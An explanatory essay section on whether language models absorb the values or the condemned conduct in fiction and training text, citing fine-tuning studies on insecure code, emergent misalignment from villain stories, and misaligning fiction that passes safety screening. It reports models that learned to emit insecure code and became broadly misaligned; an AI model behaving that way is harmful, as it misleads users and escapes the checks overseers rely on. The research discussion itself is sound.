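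Training a model on a statement of values doesn't guarantee that it adopts them. Even after training on documents about Claude's constitution, the models that Kutasov and colleagues tested gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Stories may help by showing a character who lives by the values. Marks and colleagues see the constitution as partly describing a new kind of character, since few AIs in fiction are comfortable with being switched off.

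The values in Anthropic's stories came from the constitution, though, just as the values in Riedl's pharmacy stories came from the researchers. These stories show that fiction can transmit values somebody has already written down, but not that a model would learn good values from literature in general.

### Copying what a story condemns

Literature also depicts much conduct that its writers condemn. To test whether this condemnation affects what models learn, researchers could write the same events twice, once so that readers approve of the helper's revenge and once so that they are appalled, and compare the advice given by assistants trained on each version. None of the story experiments above made this comparison. The narration in the sabotage stories neither commented on the harmful advice nor described the characters' thoughts, so a disapproving narrator might have made a difference.

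The closest comparison used computer code. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) fine-tuned the small model Llama 3.2 3B on text that treated security flaws in different ways, then asked it for new code.

| Text added in fine-tuning | Answers with insecure code |
|---|---|
| Insecure code presented as correct | 83.3% |
| Insecure code with warnings such as "DO NOT USE" | 76.7% |
| Explanations of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
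| Passing references, including fiction about hacking | 23.3% |
| None (no fine-tuning) | 16.7% |
| Extra examples of secure code | 10.0% |

The warnings apparently did little good, although every answer from the model trained on them contained a warning. The model had learned to imitate its training text by writing "DO NOT USE" and then the insecure code, which does not help someone who wants a working program. The percentages would fit 30 answers for each kind of text, in which case the first two rows differ by only two answers, too few to show that warnings have no effect. A novel's stance is also much subtler than a label on code, and larger models may treat both differently.

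*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the parts of a model linked to emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents didn't reliably make models misbehave, but fine-tuning on generated questions and answers with the same content did. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) also found that human-written data caused broad misbehaviour only when the model was already slightly misaligned or became slightly incoherent.

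This is reassuring for anyone who worries about models reading *Dracula*, but it isn't evidence that the models understood the villains were in the wrong. Vetter and colleagues think the form or phrasing of the generated answers made the difference. The affinity effect suggests that villains may instead be too unlike an assistant to influence it much. If so, a kindly doctor who lies to his patients for their own good might be a worse influence than a vampire. Harmful fiction can also be hard to spot. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data, mostly fiction and role-play, could pass safety screening and still misalign a small model.

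One precaution is to remove training documents that show bad conduct. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) includes instructions for a model that checks generated documents about ChatGPT before they are used in training. The checker must reject any document in which ChatGPT actually breaks its constitution, even if the writer calls this a failure. It may accept criticism of ChatGPT, because it judges ChatGPT's conduct in the document and not the writer's opinion.

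That rule makes sense for documents about an assistant, since a model might copy the failure and ignore the criticism. If it were applied to people in novels, it would exclude *Huckleberry Finn* because of the letter Huck writes to Miss Watson. A model trained on the novel would practice predicting both Huck's loyalty to Jim and his belief that helping Jim is a sin. Which of these affected the model's conduct could depend on how often each appears and how much Huck resembles an assistant, neither of which reflects Twain's view of slavery.
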